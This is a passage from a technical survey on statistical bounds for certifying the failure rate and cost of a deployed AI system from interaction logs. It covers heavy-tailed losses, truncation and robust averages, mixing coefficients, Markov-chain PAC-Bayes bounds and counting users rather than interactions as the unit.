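$$e^{-x}\le1-x+\frac{x^p}{p}.$$

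Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, derived uniform, information-theoretic and PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with such a moment. In October 2026, Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, recovered the one-sided result for averages with the same constants. They also extended it to other functions of independent data, such as the median of several group averages. For one model fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

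$$R\le r+m_p^{1/p}\left(\frac{p}{p-1}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

The interactions have to be independent, but they don't need the same distribution if $m_p$ is an average over the log. The bound still depends logarithmically on the confidence level, but it tightens more slowly with more data, at the rate $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which Aminian also finds.

Suppose the company assumes that $m_p^{1/p}$ is at most 10 dollars. The table shows what this implies for different values of $p$, with a log of a million interactions and 95% confidence.

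| Assumed moment $p$ | Largest one-in-a-million cost allowed | Margin above the observed average | Growth in the log needed to halve the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | $0.024 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | $100,000 | $0.21 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | $1,000,000 | $1.62 | 64 times |
| 1.1 | $2,850,000 | $3.91 | 2,048 times |

These margins are close to the smallest possible. Suppose a system has a loss of $M$ with probability $q$ and no loss otherwise, with $q$ chosen so that a log of length $n$ is loss-free with probability $\delta$. A certificate that gave a bound below $qM$ on a loss-free log would be wrong for this system with probability at least $\delta$. For the largest $M$ that the moment allows, the margin on such a log must therefore be at least about $m_p^{1/p}(\ln(1/\delta)/n)^{(p-1)/p}$. The formula of Eshima and colleagues exceeds this minimum by at most 45% for any $p$, so a company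 that wants a much smaller margin needs a stronger assumption or more data.

The inequality also helps with a problem that Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, left open. They asked for a PAC-Bayes bound valid at every log length that assumes only a bounded moment of order below 2. Supermartingales for such losses existed, but they gave no closed formula for the risk. For an upper bound on non-negative losses, the derivation above supplies one:

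$$R(\rho)\le r(\rho)+\frac{\lambda^{p-1}}{p}\,m_p(\rho)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n\lambda}.$$

### Truncated and robust averages

An older approach is to limit the influence of large losses before averaging. Pierre Alquier proposed truncation for PAC-Bayes bounds in 2006. The operator picks a threshold $t$ and splits each loss into a capped part and an excess:

$$\ell=\min(\ell,t)+[\ell-t]_+ .$$

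The capped part lies between 0 and $t$, so any bound for bounded losses applies once it is divided by $t$. The operator then adds the most that the excess could contribute to the mean, which is $m_2/(4t)$ if the second moment $m_2$ is known. Lowering the threshold $t$ tightens the bound on the capped part but increases the amount added for the excess.

*A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) shows how to balance the two. With a finite $p$-th moment, the error shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which goes from $1/\sqrt n$ at $p=2$ towards $1/n$ as $p$ grows. The paper's refinement discards losses above $t$ instead of capping them, but its expression for the discarded part omits the term $t\,\mathbb P(\ell>t)$. This makes the stated allowance too small for some losses when $p>2$, a problem that capping avoids.

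They also derive a bound that uses the variance instead of the raw second moment. This helps when losses have a large mean but vary little around it. For rare failures, the variance and the second moment are almost equal, so using the variance doesn't help. Their bound lets the operator choose the threshold after seeing the log, but this raises the confidence term on the example log from 3.0 to 15.8.

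Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, replaces the sharp cap with a smooth one. The estimate is

$$\hat R_\psi=\frac sn\sum_{i=1}^n\psi\!\left(\frac{\ell_i}{s}\right),\qquad \psi(u)=u-\frac{u^3}{6}\ \text{ for }0\le u\le\sqrt2,$$

and $\psi$ stays at $2\sqrt2/3$, about 0.94, for larger $u$. Small losses count almost in full, while no loss counts for more than $0.94s$. With $s^2=nm_2/(2\ln(1/\delta))$, the true mean exceeds this estimate by more than $\sqrt{2m_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. The margin is the same as for the ordinary average, and the estimate can never be higher than that average, so the robust certificate is at least as tight.

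In the earlier version of the example log, nine failures cost 100 dollars each and the tenth cost a million. With an assumed second moment of 10^6 squared dollars, which is what a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars produces, the margin is 2.45 dollars per interaction. Adding this margin to the ordinary average of 1.00 dollar gives a certificate of 3.45 dollars. Holland's estimate reduces the large loss to about 385,000 dollars, which lowers the certificate to 2.83 dollars. Without the million-dollar failure, both certificates would be 2.45 dollars, nearly all of it from the assumed second moment.

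Holland's general PAC-Bayes theorem is less satisfactory. It requires three finite moments and includes a term for the quality of the prior. Holland warns that this term may grow with $n$ and cancel the benefit of more data. The theorem also adds $m_2/\sqrt n$ to the bound, so the bound depends on the currency unit. With the second moment assumed above, this term is 1,000 dollars if the company measures costs in dollars and 1 dollar if it measures them in thousands of dollars.

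Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, describe such non-shrinking terms as a common weakness of bounds for unbounded losses. Here the operator can avoid it by using $\psi$ in the earlier derivation, since $e^{-\psi(u)}\le1-u+u^2/2$ as well. The result is

$$R(\rho)\le\hat R_\psi(\rho)+\frac{m_2(\rho)}{2s}+\frac{s\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n},$$

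with $s$ fixed in advance. It is the one-sided KL bound with $\lambda=1/s$ and a lower estimate.

Robust averages matter more for choosing a model than for certifying one. If a good model has one extreme loss in the log, its ordinary average may be higher than a worse model's. The company would then deploy the worse model with a valid certificate. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, found that picking the candidate with the lowest Catoni-type robust average keeps the logarithmic dependence on $\delta$, and that no comparable guarantee holds for picking the lowest ordinary average.

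### When an f-divergence is still needed

The table shows the main bounds for the plain failure count in the example log, in failures per million. The first two use $\lambda=1/2$. The last two assume a variance of 0.00001, as before.

| Method | One model, δ = 0.05 | 100 candidates, δ = 0.05 | One model, δ = 0.001 | 100 candidates, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided KL | 21.3 | 33.6 | 31.8 | 44.0 |
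| Supermartingale bound of Haddouche and Guedj | 26.5 | 38.8 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| Truncation bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | 48 | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Chi-square | 24.1 | 151 | 110 | 1,010 |

All four bounds require at most a finite second moment. The chi-square bound does much worse with 100 candidates because it controls errors in both directions, including large overestimates, which can't invalidate a certificate. An operator therefore has little reason to use it for independent, non-negative losses.

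Losses can be negative, for instance when a company subtracts an interaction's revenue or uses audit weights to correct a judge's false flags. The one-sided argument for the ordinary average then fails, because a single very negative loss can pull the average far below the true mean. If the second moment is finite, the operator can keep KL by using a robust average, because the inequality for $\psi$ also holds for negative losses once $\psi$ is extended symmetrically. An operator who has to report the ordinary average needs an f-divergence or a similar measure instead of KL. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* also covers infinite variance, with the same slow rate as the one-sided bounds.

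The theorem of Alquier and Guedj remains useful mainly for correlated interactions. Every KL bound here multiplies expectations over separate interactions, or at least requires control of each interaction's loss given the ones before it. Their theorem requires only a bound on a moment of the whole log's error. An operator may be able to bound that moment even when neither of the other approaches is possible.

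### Certifying costs with a power-law tail

Suppose that the ten failures in the example log cost 30,000 dollars in total and that none cost more than 10,000. The observed average is then 3 cents per interaction. Before collecting the log, the company set a threshold of $t=10{,}000$ dollars and assumed that costs above it follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb P(\ell>s)\le\mathbb P(\ell>t)\left(\frac ts\right)^{\alpha}\quad\text{for }s\ge t .$$

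Moments of order below $\alpha$ are then finite. The company can truncate at $t$ and use half of the error probability for each part.

1. **Costs up to the threshold.** Dividing the capped costs by 10,000 puts them between 0 and 1, with an average of 3 per million. The kl bound with $\ln(1/0.025)=3.69$ gives 10.4 per million, which is 10.4 cents per interaction.
2. **The chance of exceeding the threshold.** No cost in a million interactions exceeded it, so its probability is at most 3.69 per million.
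3. **Costs beyond the threshold.** Integrating the power law from $t$ upwards gives an average excess of at most $\mathbb P(\ell>t)\,t/(\alpha-1)$, or $3.69/(\alpha-1)$ cents.

The certificate is the sum of the first and third amounts.

| Assumed exponent $\alpha$ | Variance | Allowance for the tail | Certified average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Finite | 1.8 cents | 12.3 cents |
| 2 | Can be infinite | 3.7 cents | 14.1 cents |
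| 1.5 | Can be infinite | 7.4 cents | 17.8 cents |
| 1.2 | Can be infinite | 18.4 cents | 28.9 cents |
| 1.1 | Can be infinite | 36.9 cents | 47.3 cents |
| 1 or less | Can be infinite | Unlimited | None |

The certificate depends mainly on how close the tail exponent is to 1, where the mean becomes infinite, and surprisingly little on whether the variance is finite. Lowering the exponent from 3 to 1.5 makes the variance infinite but raises the certificate by less than half. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 more than doubles the certificate.

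The log doesn't determine the exponent $\alpha$, because it contains no costs above the threshold. Even if the same power law described the costs of all ten failures, the usual estimate of $\alpha$ would have a standard error of about $\alpha/\sqrt{10}$. An estimate of 1.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.4, which includes exponents for which no certificate exists.

A contractual limit on damages would make the exponent unnecessary. If no interaction could cost the company more than 100,000 dollars, it could divide all costs by that amount and use the kl bound with the full error probability. The resulting bound is 40.8 cents per interaction, whatever the distribution of costs below the cap.

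Some companies may have a different cap for each candidate, such as a refund limit that depends on the product. *PAC-Bayes unleashed* (Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues, 2020) covers this case with a KL bound in which each candidate has its own known maximum loss. But the bound uses only the size of the maximum, not how rarely losses occur. For one model with a maximum of 100,000 dollars, it adds at least 245 dollars to the observed 3 cents.

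## Correlated interactions: bounds that use fading dependence

Real interactions depend on one another, so the KL bounds for independent losses no longer apply. The theorem of Alquier and Guedj still applies if the operator can bound its moment term $M_2$, the mean squared gap between a log's empirical and expected rates. The operator can do this when the dependence between two interactions fades as they get farther apart. The certificate then covers the long-run rate and assumes that the traffic is stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same over time.

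### How to measure fading dependence

Take an event $A$ that concerns one interaction and an event $B$ that concerns the interaction $k$ places later. If the two interactions are independent, the probability of both events is $\mathbb P(A)\,\mathbb P(B)$. The α-mixing coefficient is the largest departure from this product:

$$\alpha_k=\sup_{A,B}\big|\mathbb P(A\cap B)-\mathbb P(A)\,\mathbb P(B)\big| .$$

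It is 0 for independent interactions and never exceeds 1/4. It reaches 1/4 if $B$ occurs exactly when $A$ does and $A$ has probability 1/2, because 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

In the earlier ten-week example, half of all weeks are attack weeks in the long run, and each week has an 80% chance of matching the one before. Two neighbouring weeks are both attack weeks with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 0.25 if weeks were independent. The coefficient for neighbouring weeks is the difference, 0.15. Each further week of separation multiplies the coefficient by 0.6, so it falls to 0.054 for weeks three apart and 0.0015 for weeks ten apart.

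### From covariances to an effective sample size

The variance of an average is a sum over all pairs of interactions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

With independent interactions, only the terms with $i=j$ survive, and the variance is $R(1-R)/n$. Correlation adds the rest.

In the ten-week example, the long-run rate is 17.5 failures per million interactions. If the log's million interactions were independent, its average failure rate would have a variance of 17.5, in squared failures per million. Switching between calm and attack weeks adds 50.9, which brings the variance to 68.4, 3.9 times as large. The typical error rises from 4.2 to 8.3 failures per million. The log's effective sample size is 256,000, meaning it gives as precise an estimate of the long-run rate as 256,000 independent interactions would.

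That calculation used the true failure rates. An operator who knows only the mixing coefficients can use the fact that the covariance of two losses between 0 and 1 is at most $\alpha_k$. Alquier and Guedj add these up to get

$$M_2\le\frac1n\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\alpha_{|k|} .$$

If the coefficients shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

### Rare failures and Rio's inequality

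This bound is loose on the example log, even if the interactions are independent. In that case the only remaining term is $\alpha_0$, which is 1/4 because some event about an interaction has a probability near one half. For one fixed system at 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{0.25/(10^6\times0.05)}$, or 2,236 per million, so the certificate is 2,246 per million, over 200 times the observed rate. It is this loose because the mixing coefficient allows for any event, including common ones, while the variance of a failure with a rate of 10 per million is only 0.00001.

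A covariance inequality that Emmanuel Rio proved in 1993 takes rarity into account. Its derivation is short for non-negative losses. The covariance of two such losses $U$ and $V$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U,V)=\int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty\big[\mathbb P(U>x,V>y)-\mathbb P(U>x)\,\mathbb P(V>y)\big]\,dx\,dy .$$

The size of the bracket is at most $\alpha_k$, and it is also at most $\mathbb P(U>x)$ and at most $\mathbb P(V>y)$. Integrating the smallest of these three limits gives

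$$|\mathrm{Cov}(U,V)|\le\int_0^{\alpha_k}Q_U(t)\,Q_V(t)\,dt ,$$

where $Q_U(t)$ is the level that $U$ exceeds with probability $t$. For a yes-or-no failure, $Q(t)$ is 1 up to $t=R$ and 0 beyond, so the covariance is at most the smaller of $\alpha_k$ and $R$. Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, prove a slightly sharper version with $R(1-R)$ in place of $R$. They also point out that Rio's coefficients are twice as large as the ones defined here, which matters to anyone copying a formula.

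The moment term for one fixed system is now

$$M_2\le\frac{1}{n}\Big(R+2\sum_{k\ge1}\min(\alpha_k,R)\Big).$$

The unknown rate $R$ appears on both sides of $R-r\le\sqrt{M_2/\delta}$, so the certificate is the largest $R$ that satisfies the inequality.

For independent interactions, this brings the certificate down from 2,246 to 37 per million. With dependence, the improvement is only partial, because at a failure rate of 10 per million a covariance stays at its limit until $\alpha_k$ falls below 0.00001. The bound therefore has to allow for failures that always come in long runs.

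The ten-week example shows how pessimistic this can be. If each record reveals whether it came from a calm or an attack week, the coefficients stay above 0.0015 across the whole log, which is over 80 times the failure rate. The bound therefore sets every covariance to its limit, and the effective sample size is 1 instead of 256,000. The true covariance of two failures in the same week is about 112,000 times smaller than the limit. Alquier and Guedj acknowledge that α-mixing is a very stringent condition, because their proof only needs the covariances of the losses themselves.

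### Stronger forms of mixing

Two other coefficients suit rare failures better, but they require stronger assumptions about the traffic. Both measure how much knowing the past changes the probability of events at least $k$ steps ahead. The β-mixing coefficient $\beta_k$ averages this change over possible pasts, and the φ-mixing coefficient $\varphi_k$ takes its largest value over them.

With φ-mixing, the chance of a second failure given a first is within $\varphi_k$ of $R$, so the covariance of the two failures is at most $R\varphi_k$, a bound proportional to the failure rate. The variance is then at most $1+2\sum_k\varphi_k$ times its value for independent interactions, and dividing $n$ by that factor gives a lower limit on the effective sample size.

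β-mixing allows an operator to replace dependent data by independent copies at a known cost. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, use it for losses with sub-Weibull tails. In their bound the analyst picks the effective sample size. A larger choice reduces the sampling error but puts less distance between the observations, which increases the cost of treating them as independent. They leave the constants in the proofs.

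A simpler version for failure counts has explicit constants. Split the log into $b$ interleaved parts, each made up of every $b$-th interaction. With probability at least $1-n\beta_b$, all the parts match copies whose interactions are independent. The one-sided KL bound for failure rates then becomes

$$R(\rho)\le\frac43\,r(\rho)+\frac{8b}{3n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac1{\delta'}\Big),\qquad \delta=\delta'+n\beta_b .$$

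The table applies all four methods to the example log, for one fixed system. We assume a process that moves between two equally common states. So $\alpha_k$ starts at 1/4, the other two coefficients start at 1/2, and all three halve over the same number of interactions. The β-mixing column uses $b$ = 25, 250 and 2,500, which keeps $n\beta_b$ below 0.025. Figures are in failures per million.

| Dependence halves every | α-mixing, Alquier and Guedj | α-mixing with Rio's limit | β-mixing | φ-mixing |
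|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 2,246 | 37 | 21 | 37 |
| 1 interaction | 3,883 | 444 | 259 | 58 |
| 10 interactions | 12,023 | 3,126 | 2,473 | 318 |
| 100 interactions | 37,993 | 20,285 | 24,606 | 2,915 |

Of the four versions, only the β-mixing one has a logarithmic penalty for confidence and for choosing among candidates. The others rely on Chebyshev's inequality and keep the $\sqrt K$ penalty. But even the φ-mixing bound is nearly 300 times the observed rate when dependence takes 100 interactions to halve, a very short span in a log of a million.

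### Costs with no upper limit, and a missing factor of 8

For unbounded losses, Alquier and Guedj's Proposition 9 trades moments against mixing. Choose $q>1$ and $s>2$ with $1/q+2/s=1$. For one fixed system, the proposition states that

$$M_2\le\frac1n\,\big(\mathbb E[\ell^s]\big)^{2/s}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\alpha_{|k|}^{1/q} .$$

A finite variance isn't enough here, because $s=2$ would make every term in the sum equal to 1. α-mixing allows a rarer loss to keep recurring for longer once it has occurred. Alquier and Guedj believed the $s=3$ case was the first PAC-Bayes bound for time series that assumed neither bounded losses nor exponential moments.

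The proof uses a covariance inequality with a constant of 8, which *On the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem for real-valued empirical functions* (2025) also derives. The 8 appears in the last line of the proof but not in the proposition, so an operator who copies the proposition's formula gets a margin $\sqrt8$ (about 2.8) times smaller than the proof supports.

Suppose each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of costing a million dollars, and dependence halves every 10 interactions. With $s=4$ and $q=2$, the printed formula gives a margin of 760 dollars per interaction. Restoring the 8 raises it to 2,149 dollars.

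The printed formula is correct, however, for losses that are never negative, because applying Hölder's inequality to the integral above bounds the covariance by $\alpha_k^{1/q}(\mathbb E[\ell^s])^{2/s}$, with a constant of 1. It is false for losses that can be negative. For example, if independent losses are +1 or −1 dollar with equal probability, their average has variance $1/n$, but the formula with $s=3$ gives an upper bound of only $0.63/n$. An operator whose losses can be negative therefore has to keep the constant of 8.

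Lovas and Tukora handle heavy tails under α-mixing by splitting the data into consecutive blocks and taking the median of the block averages. They assume only that some moment of order above 1 is finite. The median suits noisy measurements but not rare events. If an operator splits the example log into more than 20 blocks, most blocks contain no failures, so the estimated failure rate is zero.

### Markov chains and the pseudo-spectral gap

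Mixing coefficients apply to any process whose dependence on its past fades over time. A Markov chain is a narrower model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A matrix $P$ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and the stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time spent in each. The calm and attack weeks form a chain with two states.

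The eigenvalues of $P$ show how fast the chain's dependence on its starting state fades. The largest is always 1. In the weekly example, the other is 0.6, so dependence is multiplied by 0.6 each week. The spectral gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue, which is 0.4 here. This definition works for reversible chains, which look the same run forwards or backwards. Real traffic usually isn't reversible, because people ask follow-up questions after the original question.

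Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, introduced a version for chains in general. Let $P^*$ be the transition matrix of the chain run backwards. Taking $m$ steps forwards and then $m$ steps backwards always gives a reversible chain, whose spectral gap $\gamma$ is well defined. The pseudo-spectral gap is

$$\gamma_{\rm ps}=\max_{m\ge1}\frac{\gamma\big((P^*)^mP^m\big)}{m}.$$

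For the weeks, $m=1$ gives $1-0.6^2=0.64$ and larger $m$ gives less, so the pseudo-spectral gap is 0.64. The gap is 1 for independent observations and close to 0 for a chain that gets stuck. It is at least $1/(2t_{\rm mix})$, where the mixing time $t_{\rm mix}$ is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within 1/4 of its stationary distribution from any starting state.

Paulin proves that the average of any function with variance $V$ along a stationary chain has variance at most $4V/(n\gamma_{\rm ps})$. The bound also holds for unbounded losses, so a finite variance is enough for Alquier and Guedj's theorem if the log is a Markov chain. With the million-dollar losses above and dependence that fades at the same speed, $\gamma_{\rm ps}$ is 0.13 and the margin is 25 dollars instead of 760.

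### A PAC-Bayes bound for Markov chains

Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, combine Paulin's work with the KL change of measure. They assume that the requests form a stationary chain, that whether a response fails depends only on the current request, and that no loss exceeds a constant $c$. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and $n/10$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

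$$R(\rho)\le r(\rho)+\frac{2\lambda c^2\big(1+\frac1{n\gamma_{\rm ps}}\big)}{n-10\lambda}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\,\gamma_{\rm ps}} .$$

The proof follows the usual steps, except that a Bernstein inequality for Markov chains bounds the error of a single candidate. Paulin's published proof of the inequality was incomplete for general state spaces, and a later revision corrects it.

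For the candidate with the lowest empirical rate among $K$ with equal prior weights, the bound simplifies to

$$R\le r+\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\varepsilon)c^2\ln(K/\delta)}{n\gamma_{\rm ps}}\Big(1+\frac1{n\gamma_{\rm ps}}\Big)} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance that the operator may choose if $n$ is large enough, roughly above $50\ln(K/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2c^2\gamma_{\rm ps})$. The number of interactions appears only in the product $n\gamma_{\rm ps}$, which Karagulyan and Alquier suggest reading as an effective sample size.

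On the example log with one fixed system and a gap of 1, the formula gives a bound of 4,936 per million. The bound is this high because the proof again uses a worst-case variance. It replaces the variance of the loss with $c^2$, which is 1 for yes-or-no failures, although the actual variance is about 0.00001. Karagulyan and Alquier note that this step can be poor and that a good empirical bound on the variance would be extremely useful.

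For yes-or-no failures, the operator can keep the variance, since it is at most $R$. Setting $\lambda=n/18$ turns the second term of the general bound into a quarter of $R(\rho)$, apart from the tiny correction $1/(n\gamma_{\rm ps})$. Moving that quarter to the left side gives

$$R(\rho)\le\frac43\,r(\rho)+\frac{24}{n\gamma_{\rm ps}}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

The example log's certificate is now 85 per million at a gap of 1, or 196 per million if the company chose the system from 100 candidates. The constant in the confidence term is 24, compared with 8/3 in the corresponding bound for independent data, so allowing for a chain makes that term nine times as large even when the interactions turn out to be independent.

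The next table uses the same two-state dependence as before. Figures in the last two columns are failures per million.

| Dependence halves every | Pseudo-spectral gap | Effective sample size | Karagulyan and Alquier | With the variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 1 | 1,000,000 | 4,936 | 85 |
| 1 interaction | 0.75 | 750,000 | 5,703 | 109 |
| 10 interactions | 0.13 | 129,000 | 13,850 | 569 |
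| 100 interactions | 0.014 | 13,800 | 43,967 | 5,236 |

### Estimating the gap from the log

Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data assumed a value for the strength of dependence. If an operator assumes a gap of at least 0.1, the certificate is invalid if the true gap is 0.05 and needlessly loose if it is 0.9. Karagulyan and Alquier's main contribution is to estimate the gap from the same data.

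The estimator comes from Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*. It counts how often each state follows each other state, builds an estimated matrix $\hat P$ from the counts and computes that matrix's pseudo-spectral gap. The certificate then uses the estimate divided by $1+\varepsilon$, and its error probability grows by the chance that the estimate is off by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. For a chain with $d$ states, that chance is at most

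$$\frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon\,\gamma_{\rm ps}\sqrt{\pi_*}}\exp\!\Big(-n\,\varepsilon^2\gamma_{\rm ps}^2\,\pi_*\min\Big\{\gamma_{\rm ps},\frac1{\kappa\min(d,\kappa)}\Big\}\Big).$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, $\pi_*$ is the long-run share of the rarest state, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the most common state's share to $\pi_*$.

With 100 equally common states, a gap of 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the exponent is −50 for a log of a million interactions, and the estimate is reliable. If the most common state has a share of 10% and the rarest 1 in 10,000, the exponent is −0.00001 and the guarantee is useless. Requests that cause failures are often rare, so a log detailed enough to describe them will have rare states. Wolfer and Kontorovich also give confidence intervals that the operator can compute without knowing the gap or the rarest state's share, and which shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt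 n$.

Karagulyan and Alquier tested the method on simulated chains with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 states, run for 10 to 10,000 steps. They used a simple threshold on the state to predict a yes-or-no label. To vary the gap from nearly 0 to 1, they took a chain that got stuck in two of its states and blended it, in 21 proportions, with independent draws from the same stationary distribution.

The estimated gap was poor for very short runs and good for long ones, and it was less accurate when the true gap was small or the number of states was large. Whenever the bound based on the true gap was below 100%, the empirical bound was close to it. The results became unreliable at the smallest gaps. Most plots show a single run for each setting, although the researchers checked the estimator over 100 runs in one case.

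The simulation settings also fall outside the theorems' stated conditions. The simulations set $\varepsilon$ to $0.1/n^{1/3}$, which is 0.0046 for 10,000 steps. With that value, 20 thresholds and a gap of 1, the theorem requires about 14 million steps. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to meet the condition would widen the known-gap bound by only about 9% at 10,000 steps and 95% confidence, so the plots are still a fair guide to that bound. Another setting restricts the empirical bound to gaps above $n^{-0.1}$, or 0.40 for 10,000 steps, which may explain some of the trouble at small gaps. An operator with a million interactions could use $n^{-0.5}$ instead, which covers gaps down to 0.001 and barely loosens the bound.

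All these simulations concern large error rates. With 20 thresholds, 10,000 steps and a gap of 1, the margin at 95% confidence is about 7 percentage points.

With infinitely many states, the gap can't be estimated without strong assumptions. Karagulyan and Alquier work out one case, a sequence of numbers in which each is a fixed multiple of the last plus normally distributed noise. With a million observations, their 95% confidence bound on the relative error of the estimated gap is 11% when the gap is near 1, but 350% when the gap is 0.1, which is too loose to be useful.

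### Why the coefficients stay unknown

Dependence is harder to estimate outside Markov chains. Lovas and Tukora write that the mixing coefficients of an observed process are rarely known and are hard to estimate from a single run. Some estimators do converge to the true value as the log grows. Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, constructs one for $\sum_k\varphi_k$, the quantity that sets the effective sample size under φ-mixing. It works for every stationary ergodic process, and it diverges when the sum is infinite. But the result doesn't give a confidence interval for a log of finite length, which a certificate needs.

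No estimator could supply that interval without further assumptions. Suppose a system alternates between a quiet regime with 10 failures per million interactions and a bad one with 1,000, and each regime lasts 10 million interactions on average. The long-run rate is 505 per million. But a log of a million interactions falls entirely within a quiet regime about 45% of the time, and it then looks exactly like the log of a system whose failure rate is always 10 per million. The main obstacle to certificates based on mixing is that dependence can fade too slowly to detect from the log. The operator has to use other information to assume how quickly it fades, and the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption. Estimators for finite Markov chains avoid the problem by assuming that the recorded states include everything that affects the future, which rules out a hidden regime.

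### Whether a usage log is a Markov chain

Karagulyan and Alquier's assumptions require fixed transition probabilities, which excludes daily cycles, product launches and changes in who uses the system. They also require a fixed failure probability for each state, so the log can't span a model update. The chain's starting state must be drawn from its long-run distribution. If a log instead begins in a known state with a long-run share of 1%, Paulin's correction lowers the working error probability from 0.05 to 0.000025, which raises the example log's certificate at a gap of 1 from 85 to 268 per million.

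The hardest requirement to meet is that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. In a chat, the state has to include the whole conversation, because the next request and the risk of failure both depend on it. An agent's state includes its instructions, its earlier actions and the files it has changed. Such states almost never repeat, so the operator can't count transitions between them. An agent that erases its memory and restarts from the same point after every task comes closer to meeting this requirement, because its log splits into independent cycles.

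The gap is tiny when one log covers many users. Suppose each of the 100,000 users has habits that follow a separate reversible chain with spectral gap $g$, and a randomly chosen user sends each request. The full state includes the habits of all 100,000 users, and each user's habits can change only once in every 100,000 interactions on average. The combined chain has a spectral gap of $g/100{,}000$, which is zero if habits never change, and its pseudo-spectral gap is about twice as large. A million interactions have an effective sample size of $20g$, which is at most 20 for habits that persist, and the certificate exceeds 100%.

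Bursts of traffic fade within minutes or hours, so mixing describes them reasonably well. Users' lasting habits create dependence that doesn't fade with distance in the log but is confined to each user's own interactions.

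## Making the user or session the unit

The company can handle correlation among a user's own interactions by counting users instead of interactions. Each user gets a loss of 1 if they met at least one failure during the logged period and 0 otherwise. If users are independent of one another, these 100,000 losses are independent too, however strongly each user's interactions are correlated, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies unchanged. With 7 affected users, it gives an upper bound of 13.1 per 100,000 users at 95% confidence. If the company chose the system from 100 candidates, the union bound raises this to 20.7 per 100,000.

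The bound covers the users' average chance of failure even if that chance differs from user to user. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that unequal chances make a count this low even less likely than equal chances with the same average.

The user-level bound limits the share of users who meet at least one failure, not the failure rate per interaction. If each of the 7 affected users had met a hundred failures, the bound would still be 13.1 per 100,000, but the observed rate per interaction would be 70 times as high. The bound also depends on how long the log runs, because someone who meets no failure in ten weeks may meet one in a year. It applies to new users drawn from the same population, so it doesn't cover people already in the log who come back next month.

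A company could count conversations instead, which gives it more units and sometimes a more useful claim. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a company that accepts a customer-support model only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. The company then has to decide where a conversation ends and whether an abandoned one counts as a failure.

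Conversations can be treated as independent units only if those from the same user are independent of each other. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations between people and language models and found 65 significant associations when treating each exchange as independent. After a correction that included resampling whole conversations, 30 were no longer significant. But the conversations came from only four people, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the exchanges. Four users are too few to estimate differences between users, so Schessl treats the user-level analysis only as a sensitivity check.

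### Returning to a rate per interaction

The failure rate per interaction is a ratio of two user-level averages: failures per user divided by interactions per user. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe how Microsoft uses such ratios in online experiments. If user $j$ has $N_j$ interactions and $S_j$ failures, and there are $K$ users, the variance of the observed rate is approximately

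$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S_j-R\,N_j)}{K\,(\mathbb E N_j)^2}.$$

In a simulation where heavier users had higher click rates, the true rate per page view was 0.667. A standard mixed-effects model, which gives users more equal weight, estimated 0.547. Treating page views as independent gave the right rate but a standard error of 0.0052, when the true one was 0.0090. The ratio method gave a standard error of 0.0091.

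The estimate of this variance from the log is the square of Miller's clustered standard error, so on the example log it depends on the same one to three users. An operator can instead assume a value for the correlation and calculate its effect.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For users with $m$ interactions each, it is $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two outcomes from the same user. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, gives the version for unequal groups:

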